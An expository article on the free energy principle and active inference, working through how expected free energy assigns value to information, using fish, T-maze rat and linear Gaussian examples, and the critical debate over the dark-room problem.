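# Epistemic value in active inference: is curiosity built into every self-organizing agent?

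## What does the free energy principle claim about agents?

The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience and theoretical biology, holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimizing surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model assigns to an observation. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed the principle since the early 2000s, and active inference is the theory of action that he and his colleagues drew from it. An active inference agent scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy and favours the one with the lowest score. Information that the agent expects to gain lowers the score, so the agent will sometimes take extra steps to find something out. Researchers call this expected gain epistemic value and often treat it as a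 formal account of curiosity.

Some advocates go much further. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, call curiosity an "existential imperative" of intelligent systems, which would make it necessary for every intelligent system. Whether the mathematics supports them depends on what the free energy principle claims, and its advocates have used it to claim several things.

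### Why persisting means avoiding surprise

*“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior* retells a comparison that Friston and his colleague Klaas Stephan make between a snowflake and a bird. Each can exist only within limits. The snowflake melts above a certain temperature and can do nothing to prevent it. The bird tolerates a wider range of conditions and also acts on its surroundings to stay within that range.

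Most of the states that a bird's matter could occupy are not states of a living bird. An organism keeps returning to the limited set of states in which it can survive, so the probability distribution over its states has low entropy, as *Answering Schrödinger's question* puts it. Entropy is average surprise, so Friston can turn the long-run requirement to stay alive into a short-run requirement to avoid improbable observations.

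Suppose a fish thrives in deep water, does badly in the shallows, and can sense only whether the water around it is warm or cool. The depth is a hidden state, a fact about the world that the fish cannot sense directly. The warm or cool reading is an observation. A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states. In the fish's model, deep water has a probability of 0.75 and shallow water 0.25, and a warm reading is 90% likely in the shallows and 10% likely in the deep. The probability of a warm reading is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and that of a cool one is 0.7. The surprise of a warm reading is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and that of a cool reading is about 0.36 nats.

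The entropy of the readings is their average surprise, which is 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.61 nats. For a fish whose water is cool 99% of the time, the entropy is only 0.06 nats.

These probabilities describe the life of this kind of fish. Warm water may be abundant in the lake, but it is improbable under the model because these fish are seldom in it. A species that lives on mudflats would need different probabilities. The same distribution therefore both predicts what the animal will sense and specifies where it has to be.

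### A bound that an agent can compute

To compute the surprise of an observation, an agent would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden state that might have produced it. This is easy with two depths but infeasible with all the possible causes of an image on a retina. The solution is to turn the sum into an optimization, in which the agent holds an approximate belief about the hidden state, written q(s), and improves it step by step. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) recounts how this method came from physics and then machine learning. In this literature, "belief" means only a probability distribution, so a fish or a thermostat can have one without holding any opinion.

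The optimization requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the distributions match and is never negative. After a warm reading, the fish's probability of being in the shallows rises from 0.25 to 0.225/0.3 = 0.75 by Bayes' rule. The divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.75 × ln 3 + 0.25 × ln(1/3), about 0.55 nats.

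Variational free energy, F, compares the belief q(s) with the generative model p(o,s), the joint probability of observation o and hidden state s. The symbol E_q stands for an average over hidden states weighted by q, and D for the divergence just defined:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

= E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

= D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o)

The second line splits the joint probability into p(s|o), the answer Bayes' rule would give, times p(o), the probability of the observation. The remaining average is a divergence, which cannot be negative, so F cannot fall below the surprise. The agent needs only the first line to compute F, and that line contains only its own belief and model. By lowering F, the agent brings its belief closer to the Bayesian answer without having to compute that answer directly.

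A different grouping of the same terms gives F as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is D[q(s) ‖ p(s)], the distance the belief has moved from where it stood before the observation. Accuracy is E_q[ln p(o|s)], how well the believed states predict what the agent sensed. Here is how three possible beliefs fare after the fish gets a warm reading, in nats:

| Probability the fish gives to the shallows | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
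|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no change of mind) | 0 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 (Bayes' rule) | 0.55 | −0.65 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 (near certainty) | 1.13 | −0.22 | 1.35 |

A nearly certain belief explains the warm reading best, but it scores worse than the belief given by Bayes' rule because it moves the fish further from its earlier belief than one reading warrants. Friston and colleagues compare this penalty to Occam's razor and point out that it limits overfitting.

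No belief can bring the fish's free energy below 1.20, the surprise of the warm reading. To lower it further, the fish has to swim to get a different reading. In cool water, the minimum is 0.36. So perception can lower free energy only as far as the surprise, but action can lower the surprise.

### From perception to planning

The free energy principle began as a theory of perception. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the first formal step was a 2003 proof that approximate inference on a free energy yields the error signals of predictive coding, the hypothesis that layers of the brain exchange predictions and prediction errors. *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006) then gave the principle its name. It started from Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century ideas about perception and proposed that inferring the causes of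 sensations and learning how those causes fit together follow the same rule. The paper also covered action. According to its abstract, a system can lower its free energy by changing how it samples the environment or by changing the distribution it encodes. By 2010, Friston was offering the principle as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides the principle's history into two phases. It describes the early argument, from survival to low entropy to free energy, as "intuitive and heuristic". In the second phase, from about 2012, Friston and others tried to ground the argument in the physics of random dynamical systems. This required a definition of a system, which they based on the Markov blanket, a set of states that carries all influence between the system's inside and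 the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The skin is the usual example for a human body. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence.

From this starting point, Friston (2013) offered what he called a heuristic proof in *Life as we know it*. It concludes that if a random dynamical system has a Markov blanket and settles into characteristic long-run behaviour, its internal states "will appear to minimize" a free energy of the blanket's states. Much of the later argument depends on the word "appear".

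Neither phase explained how an agent plans. Variational free energy evaluates a belief against an observation that has already arrived. A fish deciding whether to swim left or right has no observation from either side yet, so it can't use the formula to choose. Active inference therefore adds policies and prior preferences. A policy is a candidate sequence of actions, such as "left, then down". Prior preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent seeks. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) compares these preferences to an optimism bias, because the agent rates the sensations it wants as more likely than they would otherwise be, which makes policies that lead to them more plausible.

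Expected free energy scores a policy by averaging over the observations it might bring. Gershman traces the proposal to a 2015 paper by Friston and co-workers, who split the quantity into the value of reaching preferred outcomes and the epistemic value of what the agent would learn. They mainly claimed that this single objective settles when to explore and when to exploit what one already knows. In their account, the agent gathers information until there is none left worth having, and then its preferences determine what it does. The free energy principle had mostly been a theory about keeping predictions and sensations in line, but it now also seemed to explain why agents look for things they do not know.

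### Description, hypothesis and design advice

Advocates of the principle move between three claims that need different kinds of support. The most general is the descriptive claim that any persisting system can be described as minimizing free energy. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say that the principle is "a general description of 'things' that are defined in a particular way", not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They ask what a thing must do given that it exists, whereas most biological theories try to explain what a thing must do in order to exist. They call their answer "almost" tautological. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which doesn't teach anyone to throw a ball but gives physicists what they need to simulate the throw.

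This kind of claim applies very widely because it requires only that a system have a Markov blanket and a steady state, meaning a stable long-run distribution over its states. Millidge and colleagues note that the theory usually takes the steady state as an axiom, without explaining how the system reached it. Their examples of such steady states include convection cells in a heated liquid. Although the argument about birds and fish relied heavily on low entropy, Friston and colleagues say in a footnote that their formalism applies equally to steady states of high entropy, and that they later narrow it to low entropy to describe living things. Even the modest claim depends on technical assumptions that critics dispute.

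Writers in the field still disagree about how strongly to state the principle. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) presents free energy minimization as "a physical necessity for any system that persists over time". *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) calls the principle "a descriptive equivalence: an as-if formulation". The second wording fits the mathematics better. If the principle's assumptions hold, the description follows logically, but it does not add a force or a mechanism to the system. Similarly, a planet moves as if it minimized an action, though no part of the planet does the minimizing. In *Living models or life modelled?* (2020), the philosopher Thomas van Es applies this point to the generative model. He finds the literature unclear on whether organisms use such models or only scientists do, and argues that the models are best understood as scientists'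 tools.

The empirical claim is that brains carry out these computations, and it is more interesting because it can be false. *Models of the Translation Process and the Free Energy Principle* quotes its boldest form from the earlier literature: "any adaptive change in the brain will minimize free-energy". Da Costa and colleagues are more careful. They separate active inference as a principle from active inference as a process theory, which they call "a hypothesis concerning the computational and biological processes in the brain". The process theory predicts patterns of neural activity that experimenters can look for.

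Gershman shows that it is hard to say what a success here would confirm. If the agent may choose any q(s), minimizing F is the same as exact Bayesian inference, and no experiment on perception could distinguish the two. Distinctive predictions require added assumptions. To derive predictive coding, for example, Friston's group had to assume a hierarchical model, a belief that factorizes into Gaussians, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent to minimize it. Gershman grants that predictive coding has "ample empirical support", but that evidence supports the principle and these assumptions together, and a failed prediction would count against the whole set without showing which part was wrong. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, considers much of the debate over the principle's falsifiability misdirected, and both favourable and hostile assessments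 largely mistaken.

The prescriptive claim is advice to engineers. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, many at the company VERSES, argue in their 2022 white paper that future AI systems "must be equipped with explicit beliefs about the state of the world". They want designers to give a system a generative model and have it choose actions that minimize expected free energy.

This advice does not follow from the descriptive claim, although the white paper presents the two as one line of thought. If every persisting system already minimizes free energy under some description, then so does a chess program or a thermostat, whatever its designer intended, and there is nothing left to recommend. The white paper makes a narrower recommendation, that the system should represent its beliefs explicitly and compute with them. The case for that has to come from how well such systems work.

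The three claims also differ in which agents they would make curious. If the empirical hypothesis is right, animals with brains like ours seek information because they compute something like expected free energy, but this implies nothing about bacteria or machines that work differently. An engineer who follows the design advice gets a curious agent by choosing an objective that rewards information, but other engineers can choose different objectives. Only the descriptive claim is broad enough to cover every self-organizing agent. However, the bound derived above concerns variational free energy, which scores beliefs about observations already made and assigns no value to future ones.

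Da Costa and colleagues make the stronger claim that a persisting system's most likely courses of action are the ones that minimize expected free energy. The white paper extends its account of existence as inference "from rocks to rockstars". Together, these claims would make a rock curious in some very weak sense, unless curiosity requires more than persistence. If it does, whether any of the three claims makes curiosity universal depends on what else curiosity requires and whether every agent has it.

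## How does expected free energy put a value on information?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define the expected free energy of a policy π, at one future moment, as

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p(o,s)]

Here q(s|π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state if it follows policy π. E is the average over pairs of states and observations, with states drawn from q(s|π) and observations drawn from the agent's model of what each state produces. For a policy with several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

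The agent's goals enter G through p(o,s). Here p is a copy of the generative model used in variational free energy, biased towards the agent's prior preferences. A rat that wants cheese has a p under which it usually finds cheese, while its q gives the real odds of finding cheese on each route. Millidge and colleagues describe this as inverting the problem of action, since the agent supposes that it has reached its goals and asks which actions would most probably have led there.

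Da Costa and colleagues make each policy's probability proportional to e^−G, where G is its score, so a policy that scores 0.69 nats lower than another is twice as probable.

### Pragmatic and epistemic value

Any joint probability p(o,s) equals p(o) times p(s|o). Put this into the definition and regroup:

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p(o) − ln p(s|o)]

= −E[ln p(o)] − E[ln p(s|o) − ln q(s|π)]

≈ −E[ln p(o)] − E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)]

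= −E[ln p(o)] − E_o D[q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π)]

In the last line, p(o) represents the agent's prior preferences, and E[ln p(o)], the expected log probability of the policy's observations under those preferences, is the policy's pragmatic value. The other term, its epistemic value, measures how far an observation would move the agent's belief about the hidden state, averaged over the observations the agent might get (E_o). This term is a divergence, which cannot be negative, and it is subtracted, so expected information can only lower G. Theorists dispute whether free energy minimization requires such a term, and *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes G as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior".

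The quantity is older than active inference. Da Costa and colleagues list other names for it, including intrinsic motivation in robotics and Bayesian surprise in research on visual search. Statisticians use it to choose the most informative experiment. In information theory, it is the mutual information between hidden states and observations.

The third line of the derivation is an approximation. It replaces p(s|o), the belief that follows from an observation under the biased model, with q(s|o,π), the belief the agent would actually reach.

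### Risk and ambiguity

The joint probability also equals p(s) times p(o|s), and this gives the second standard split:

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p(s) − ln p(o|s)]

= D[q(s|π) ‖ p(s)] + E_s H[p(o|s)]

The first term is risk, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty (entropy, H) about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects (E_s). Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in a dark room, which reduces ambiguity by making what the agent sees a better guide to what is there.

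This split needs no approximation if preferences concern hidden states and the agent uses the same p(o|s) to predict observations. Often, though, a modeller knows only which observations an agent prefers. Risk is then D[q(o|π) ‖ p(o)], the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues work out how the two versions of risk differ:

D[q(s|π) ‖ p(s)] = D[q(o|π) ‖ p(o)] + E_o D[q(s|o,π) ‖ p(s|o)]

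The last term is the same one that was dropped in the third line of the first split. So the split into pragmatic and epistemic value and the split into outcome risk and ambiguity depend on the same approximation and always give the same total.

The fish from the earlier example shows how much the approximation can matter. Let its earlier probabilities for the two depths, 0.75 deep and 0.25 shallow, serve as its preferences. Suppose it considers swimming to an unfamiliar part of the lake, where it gives even odds to each depth. In nats, the three ways of scoring that policy are:

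| Split | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus pragmatic value, minus epistemic value | 0.780 | −0.368 | 0.412 |
| Risk over outcomes, plus ambiguity | 0.087 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Risk over states, plus ambiguity | 0.144 | 0.325 | 0.469 |

The missing 0.057 nats come from the difference between the two starting points. After a warm reading, the fish would put 90% on the shallows because it began at even odds, while the biased model would put 75% there because it began at 25%. Millidge and colleagues interpret the approximation as meaning only that the agent's inference succeeded. This is correct for their agents, which have preferences over observations and use their own posterior for the rest of p. The fish has preferences over states, so the gap remains even though its inference is perfect.

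Exploring and exploiting share a component, although the two splits can make them look like separate drives. Minus pragmatic value equals outcome risk plus the entropy of the predicted observations. Epistemic value equals that same entropy minus ambiguity. G is the first quantity minus the second, so the entropy cancels. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* concludes that exploration and exploitation are overlapping imperatives, not additive ones. This cancellation also explains several of the odder results about G.

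### A rat in a T-maze

The standard test case is a T-shaped maze. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) simulates a version in which a rat starts at the centre. One of the two upper arms holds a reward and the other a foot shock, and the rat does not know which is which. The bottom arm holds a cue that points to the rewarded side and is right 95% of the time. The rat can move to any of the four places, but once it enters an upper arm it cannot switch. In the maze used in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the wrong arm is empty instead of holding a shock. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which documents a software library, uses the T-maze as its worked example because it is about the smallest task in which an agent must balance the two kinds of value.

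Suppose the reward is equally likely to be on either side and the cue is right 90% of the time. The reward has a utility of 3, the shock −6, and everything else 0. To turn utilities into prior preferences, let the probability of each outcome be proportional to e raised to its utility. The rat's preferences then make a reward about 20 times as probable as nothing, and a shock about 400 times less probable. Making the probabilities sum to one adds the same constant to every action's score, which doesn't affect the choice, so the figures below leave it out.

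If the rat stays put, it gains no utility and learns nothing, so G is 0.

The agent also gains no utility at the cue. Before reading the cue, its uncertainty about the reward's location is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Afterwards it will be 90% sure of one side, which leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty. The expected information gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, so G is −0.368.

If it enters an upper arm, its expected utility is half of 3 plus half of −6, or −1.5. It also learns for certain where the reward was, so it gains the full 0.693 nats, and G is therefore 1.5 − 0.693 = 0.807.

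| Action | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the cue | 0 | 0.368 | −0.693 | 0.325 | −0.368 |
| Enter an upper arm | −1.5 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.807 |

Risk can appear negative here only because the constant is missing. The cue has the lowest score, so a rat that always takes the lowest-scoring action goes to the cue. If the rat instead chooses with probabilities proportional to e^−G, it reads the cue 43% of the time, stays put 30% and enters one of the arms 27%.

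After reading the cue, the rat expects a utility of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.1 from the arm the cue points to, and it can still gain the remaining 0.325 nats of information there. That arm now has an expected free energy of −2.425, so the rat goes there for the reward.

This one-step score gives the cue credit for the information alone. The cue would score −0.368 even if the experimenter ended the trial before the rat could use what it had read. Friston and colleagues note that an agent of this kind has not chosen the cue in order to secure the reward later. They propose a recursive version of G for agents that also consider what they would do with their new beliefs. (A reward maximizer that plans two moves ahead is a separate case.)

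The information doesn't have to concern the reward. Suppose the maze also has a box containing one of two equally likely pictures, and the rat's model includes the picture as a hidden state. Looking in the box yields 0.693 nats and scores −0.693, so the rat does this before it reads the cue. Friston and colleagues present it as a feature of their theory that expected free energy drives an agent to gather more information than its task requires, but someone who built the rat to find rewards might consider the extra information a distraction.

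### Preference strength sets the price of information

The utilities of 3 and −6 in this example ranked the outcomes and set how much each one counts relative to a nat of information. Preference strength, the factor that multiplies utilities before they become prior preferences, changes how much the outcomes count relative to information without changing their ranking.

If the utilities are multiplied by 0.2, the reward is worth 0.6 and the shock −1.2, so an arm has an expected utility of −0.3. Its score becomes 0.3 − 0.693 = −0.393, which is lower than the cue's −0.368, so the rat now gambles on an arm. It still likes rewards and dislikes shocks in the same proportion as before, but it learns more from an arm than from the cue, and the arm's expected loss of 0.3 is now too small to outweigh that difference.

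The switch happens at a preference strength of about 0.217, where the 0.325 extra nats from an arm balance its expected loss of 1.5 units of utility. One nat is worth one unit of utility at full strength and five units at a strength of 0.2.

This gamble depends on the arms being fully informative. Friston and colleagues point out that the rat learns less from the arms if their payoffs depend on chance. Suppose the better arm gives the reward only 90% of the time and a shock otherwise, and the worse arm does the reverse. Entering an arm then yields 0.368 nats, the same as the cue, but still carries the expected loss, so the cue is the better choice at any preference strength above zero.

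However strong its preferences are, the rat scores the cue better than staying put, because both have a utility of zero and the cue is more informative. The ranking of policies also stays the same if a modeller multiplies the whole of G by some factor, as Da Costa and colleagues do with what they call a temperature parameter. That factor controls how consistently the agent takes the best-scoring policy, but doesn't change how much utility the agent will give up for a nat of information.

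The definition of G does not specify how strong preferences should be. Two modellers who agree on what a rat likes and how the maze works could therefore predict opposite first moves if they chose different preference strengths.

### Novelty

So far the rat has known how its maze works and lacked only one fact about the current trial. It might also not know how reliable the cue is, or what happens in an arm it has never entered. These are uncertainties about the parameters of its generative model. Da Costa and colleagues collect the probabilities that link states to observations in a table, A, and let the agent hold beliefs about the entries. The epistemic part of G then has two terms:

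G ≈ −E[ln p(o)] − E_o D[q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π)] − E_o,s D[q(A|o,s,π) ‖ q(A)]

The second term is the same information about hidden states as before, which they also call salience. The third is novelty, the information a policy is expected to yield about the model's own parameters. They compare novelty to curiosity about "what would happen if I did that".

Their agent learns the table by counting how often each state came with each observation, and novelty shrinks as the counts grow. Suppose the rat finds a lever that either clicks or stays silent, and at first it considers every frequency of clicks equally likely. The novelty of the first press is 0.193 nats. After nine clicks and nine silences, the novelty of the next press is only 0.024 nats. The rat still can't predict whether the lever will click, but it has a good idea of how often it does.

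Information about parameters can also stay useful for longer than information about states. The location of the reward may change on the next trial, so the rat has to find it again. What it has learned about the lever remains useful for as long as the lever works the same way. Friston and colleagues say that if a rat in the T-maze did not already know that only one arm holds the reward on any trial, it would have to learn the odds in each arm separately. The arms would then attract it because it could learn those odds there.

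The same term can be estimated in much larger models. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) use a neural network to predict the next state and treat its weights as uncertain parameters. They draw several sets of weights from the agent's beliefs and compare the predictions. If the predictions for an action differ, trying it would help show which are wrong, so the action has a high parameter information gain. The gain is zero if the networks all predict the same probabilities, even when the result is random.

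### Why noise is not informative

An agent that sought out whatever it could not predict would get stuck in front of a flickering screen. Expected free energy avoids this because epistemic value is a difference between two entropies. In the form that Tschantz and colleagues compute, the information about hidden states is

H[q(o|π)] − E_s H[p(o|s)]

Epistemic value is the agent's uncertainty about the coming observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. If a screen in the maze turns black or white on the toss of a fair coin, the rat's uncertainty about the colour is 0.693 nats. Knowing where the reward is would not help the rat predict the colour, so the remaining uncertainty is also 0.693 nats, and watching the screen scores 0, the same as staying put.

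Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, give a different example, in which a robot explores an arena where strong winds disturb its sensor in some places. If the robot maximizes entropy, it goes to the windiest parts, where its readings are most uncertain. If it maximizes mutual information, it accounts for the wind still blowing after it has taken its readings, and it prefers calm areas where it can measure accurately.

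This protection is limited because the generative model determines what counts as noise. The screen and the box with the picture are equally unpredictable before the rat looks. The box has epistemic value because the rat's model treats the picture as a hidden state, something already there to discover. If the model also contained a hidden state for "the colour the screen is about to show", each toss would be worth 0.693 nats and the rat would keep watching. Even without such a state, a new screen has some novelty. A rat that does not know the screen's odds has the same reason to look at it as to press the lever, and this reason fades at the same rate.

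### When does expected free energy equal information gain?

Gershman asks when minimizing expected free energy amounts to maximizing information gain. He finds that it does so if the agent's posterior belief is exact and its observations are deterministic functions of the policy. Under the first condition alone, he writes

G = −I(π) + H[p(o|π)]

where I(π) is the information gain and H[p(o|π)] is the entropy of the observations that the agent predicts.

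This seems to conflict with the split into pragmatic and epistemic value, since his second term contains no preferences. At this stage of his argument, p(o|π) is the agent's forecast. An agent whose preferences are its own forecasts always expects to get what it prefers, so its risk is zero. The information gain equals the predicted entropy minus ambiguity, so the entropy cancels and only ambiguity is left. A rat using this version of G would score staying put and either upper arm at 0 and the cue at 0.325. It would avoid the cue, because that is the only place where the observation would be uncertain even if the rat knew the hidden state.

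His second condition then sets the predicted entropy to zero. An observation cannot carry more information than its own entropy, so the information gain is zero as well. If the policy completely determines what the agent will see, the agent learns nothing by seeing it. The equality therefore holds only because both sides are zero for every policy.

Da Costa and colleagues give a more useful condition, ignoring prior preferences. If the agent prefers all outcomes equally, pragmatic value is the same for every policy, so their scores differ only by information gain. In the T-maze, the scores become 0 for staying, −0.368 for the cue and −0.693 for an arm.

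Gershman then introduces preferences by treating the log prior probability of an outcome as its utility, as earlier papers on active inference do. His entropy term becomes minus the pragmatic value, so his formula agrees with the standard split. He also notes that high probability and high utility do not naturally go together, since someone born into poverty may think it very likely that they will lack basic goods. The usual defence of equating the two is that evolution has led animals to assign low probability to states in which their ancestors failed to reproduce.

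### When information stops mattering

The more certain an agent is of a fact, the less information it can expect to gain by checking again. Suppose the rat can take several independent readings of its 90% reliable cue. The first reading is worth 0.368 nats and the second 0.146. If those two agree, the third is worth 0.021. After that, almost any difference in utility will outweigh the value of another reading.

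Simulated animals explore less as they become more certain. In *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, an agent in a T-maze at first visits the cue before collecting the reward. After enough trials with the reward on the same side, it stops visiting the cue. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* models a habit of real rats, which often hesitate at a fork as if trying out each route in their heads. The simulated rats, like real ones, do this only in the first few trials, and they start again when the reward's location changes. So even if the account of epistemic value is fully successful, it predicts curiosity only while the agent is uncertain. In a world that never changed, an agent that learned everything its model could represent would stop exploring.

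For one widely used class of models, the agent may never start. In a linear Gaussian model, the next state is a linear function of the current one plus bell-shaped noise, and each observation is a linear function of the state plus noise of a fixed size. Control engineers use such models constantly, for example to track a moving vehicle. Koudahl and colleagues show that the ambiguity of every action in these models is

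½(n ln 2π + ln|Σ| + n)

where n is the number of sensor readings and |Σ| is the determinant of their noise covariance, a measure of its overall size. Nothing in this expression depends on what the agent does. Expected free energy is therefore risk plus a constant. Minimizing risk alone is an older method called KL control, which chooses actions so that the predicted outcomes match a target distribution.

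Whether the information gain itself is constant depends on how actions work in the model. Usually an action adds a push to the state, as a motor does. The gain then depends on how noisy the push is, not on where it takes the agent. Koudahl and colleagues compare a push of 1 unit with a push of 10 in each of two directions, and their formula gives 1.386 nats for both. Tripling the variance of the push raises the gain to 1.792 nats, so an agent that maximized only information gain would choose the noisiest push. If every push is equally noisy, each action yields the same information and the agent has no reason to explore.

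An action can also select which of several matrices multiplies the state. Larger multipliers make the agent more uncertain about the state, so an observation can resolve more uncertainty. In the paper's example, multiplying the state by 0.1 gives an information gain of 0.70 nats, and multiplying it by 100 gives 9.21 nats. An agent that pursued information alone would explore here. In the full G, however, the entropy that makes the gain vary cancels against the same entropy in pragmatic value, so the agent again acts to match its target.

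The paper concludes that expected free energy produces no exploration in any linear Gaussian model. That is slightly too strong for the multiplying case, because matching a broad target can favour an action with an uncertain result. If the target has a variance of 3 and the agent's predicted observations have a variance of 2, the agent lowers its risk by making those observations less certain. Once their variance reaches 3, it has no reason to increase it further, however much more it could learn. With equally noisy pushes, the agent doesn't have even this reason to prefer an uncertain result, so it minimizes expected free energy without being curious at all.

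## Why would an agent that avoids surprise leave a dark room?

Critics of the free energy principle often ask why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay in it. This is the dark-room problem. It is older than expected free energy, and it bears on curiosity because some defenders of the principle answer that the agent would leave the room in order to learn. The argument runs:

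1. An agent chooses its actions only to minimize surprise.
2. Nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so surprise is lower there than anywhere else.
3. An agent that only minimizes surprise would therefore enter such a room and stay.
4. Animals don't do this. They forage, play and explore.

If the last line is true, one of the first two must be false of animals.

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, finds three separate worries in this argument. First, if the dark room isn't the niche that attracts the agent, the theory should specify which niche does. Second, an animal that leaves only to return to familiar surroundings still has no evident reason to play, explore or exploit a windfall. Sims quotes Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a wolf that hunts deer only because its ancestors usually did would eat no more than its usual amount when deer became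 plentiful. Third, the theory may lack empirical content if it could explain animals staying in the room as easily as it explains them leaving.

Premise 1 is easier to give up. An animal might have habits, learned by trial and error, that drive it towards food without any model of where food comes from. Sims points out that such habits would get the animal out of the room at once. But few defenders want this answer, he notes, because they hoped to explain perception and action with a single principle. Most argue against premise 2 instead.

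### Surprise depends on the model

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) wrote up their disagreement in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston answers that premise 2 confuses the entropy of sensory signals with surprise. The signals in a dark room have low entropy because they hardly vary, but surprise also depends on the agent's model, as it did for the fish in warm water. A creature that expects light, food and company will find an empty dark room surprising and leave as soon as it can.

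Suppose a rabbit's model gives a probability of 0.5 to the sight of a meadow, 0.3 to a hedge and 0.2 to the darkness of a burrow. If the rabbit divides its time in these proportions, its average surprise is 1.03 nats. If it stays in the dark, every observation has a surprise of −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. The burrow is the most surprising of the three places even though it never changes. For a cave beetle whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise of darkness is only 0.01 nats. Friston accepts that an agent that expects darkness would stay in it, and points out that animals adapted to caves do exist.

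However, the rabbit can lower its average surprise below that of its normal life, to 0.69 nats, by never leaving the meadow. An agent that minimizes only average surprise settles on its most probable observation and stays there, so Friston's reply explains why the rabbit would choose a meadow over a dark room, but not why it would explore.

Expected free energy leads the rabbit to visit different places only if it chooses among them probabilistically. If the rabbit knows exactly what it will see in each place, it has nothing to learn, and each place's expected free energy, G, is just its surprise. A rabbit that chooses with probabilities proportional to e^−G then visits the meadow half the time, the hedge 30% and the burrow 20%, while one that always chooses the lowest G still never leaves the meadow. Sims reports a similar answer from Schwartenbeck and co-workers, who argued in 2013 that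 agents will visit several states when the differences in utility between them are small.

Thornton objects that the reply depends on a model that nobody has specified. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, each minimizing surprise under its own probability model. A patch of pink appears. One robot expects solid objects in ordinary light, so it moves about to sharpen the edge of the patch and crashes into a barrier. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects every surface to have a texture and wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The last understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four reduce their surprise. Thornton argues that if theorists may choose any model, the claim that agents minimize surprise becomes true by definition, and that if they allow no model and count only the raw frequencies of signals,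 agents should go straight to the dark room.

Friston and Clark both reply that selection limits the choice of model, because only robots with suitable models would survive or find a buyer. But selection works relative to a niche and a period of time, and Clark can't see what in the theory determines either. Friston answers that for any given environment exactly one model has the lowest free energy. Clark points out that a wood contains many kinds of animal, each adapted to it in its own way.

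Friston also concedes part of Thornton's charge. He says that agents that live in dark rooms can exist only if something can survive there. He calls this tautology "deliberate" and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom Sims quotes, objects that a tautology may give a reason to believe something is true but doesn't explain why it happens. Sims thinks the principle could still be useful for suggesting and constraining narrower hypotheses, even if it has little content of its own.

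### Predictions that do the work of desires

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the argument at predictive processing, the view that the brain's main task is to minimize prediction error, which stands in for surprise. They grant that Friston's reply gets the agent out of the room, but they object to the kind of explanation it gives. On this account, people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger in them. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

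Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Children imitate the noise of cars although nobody rewards them for it, and Skinner said they reinforce themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or could fit anything a child might do. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma for self-prediction. People may not predict how long they will stay in a room, but if proponents of the theory assume that they do anyway, no behaviour could count against the theory.

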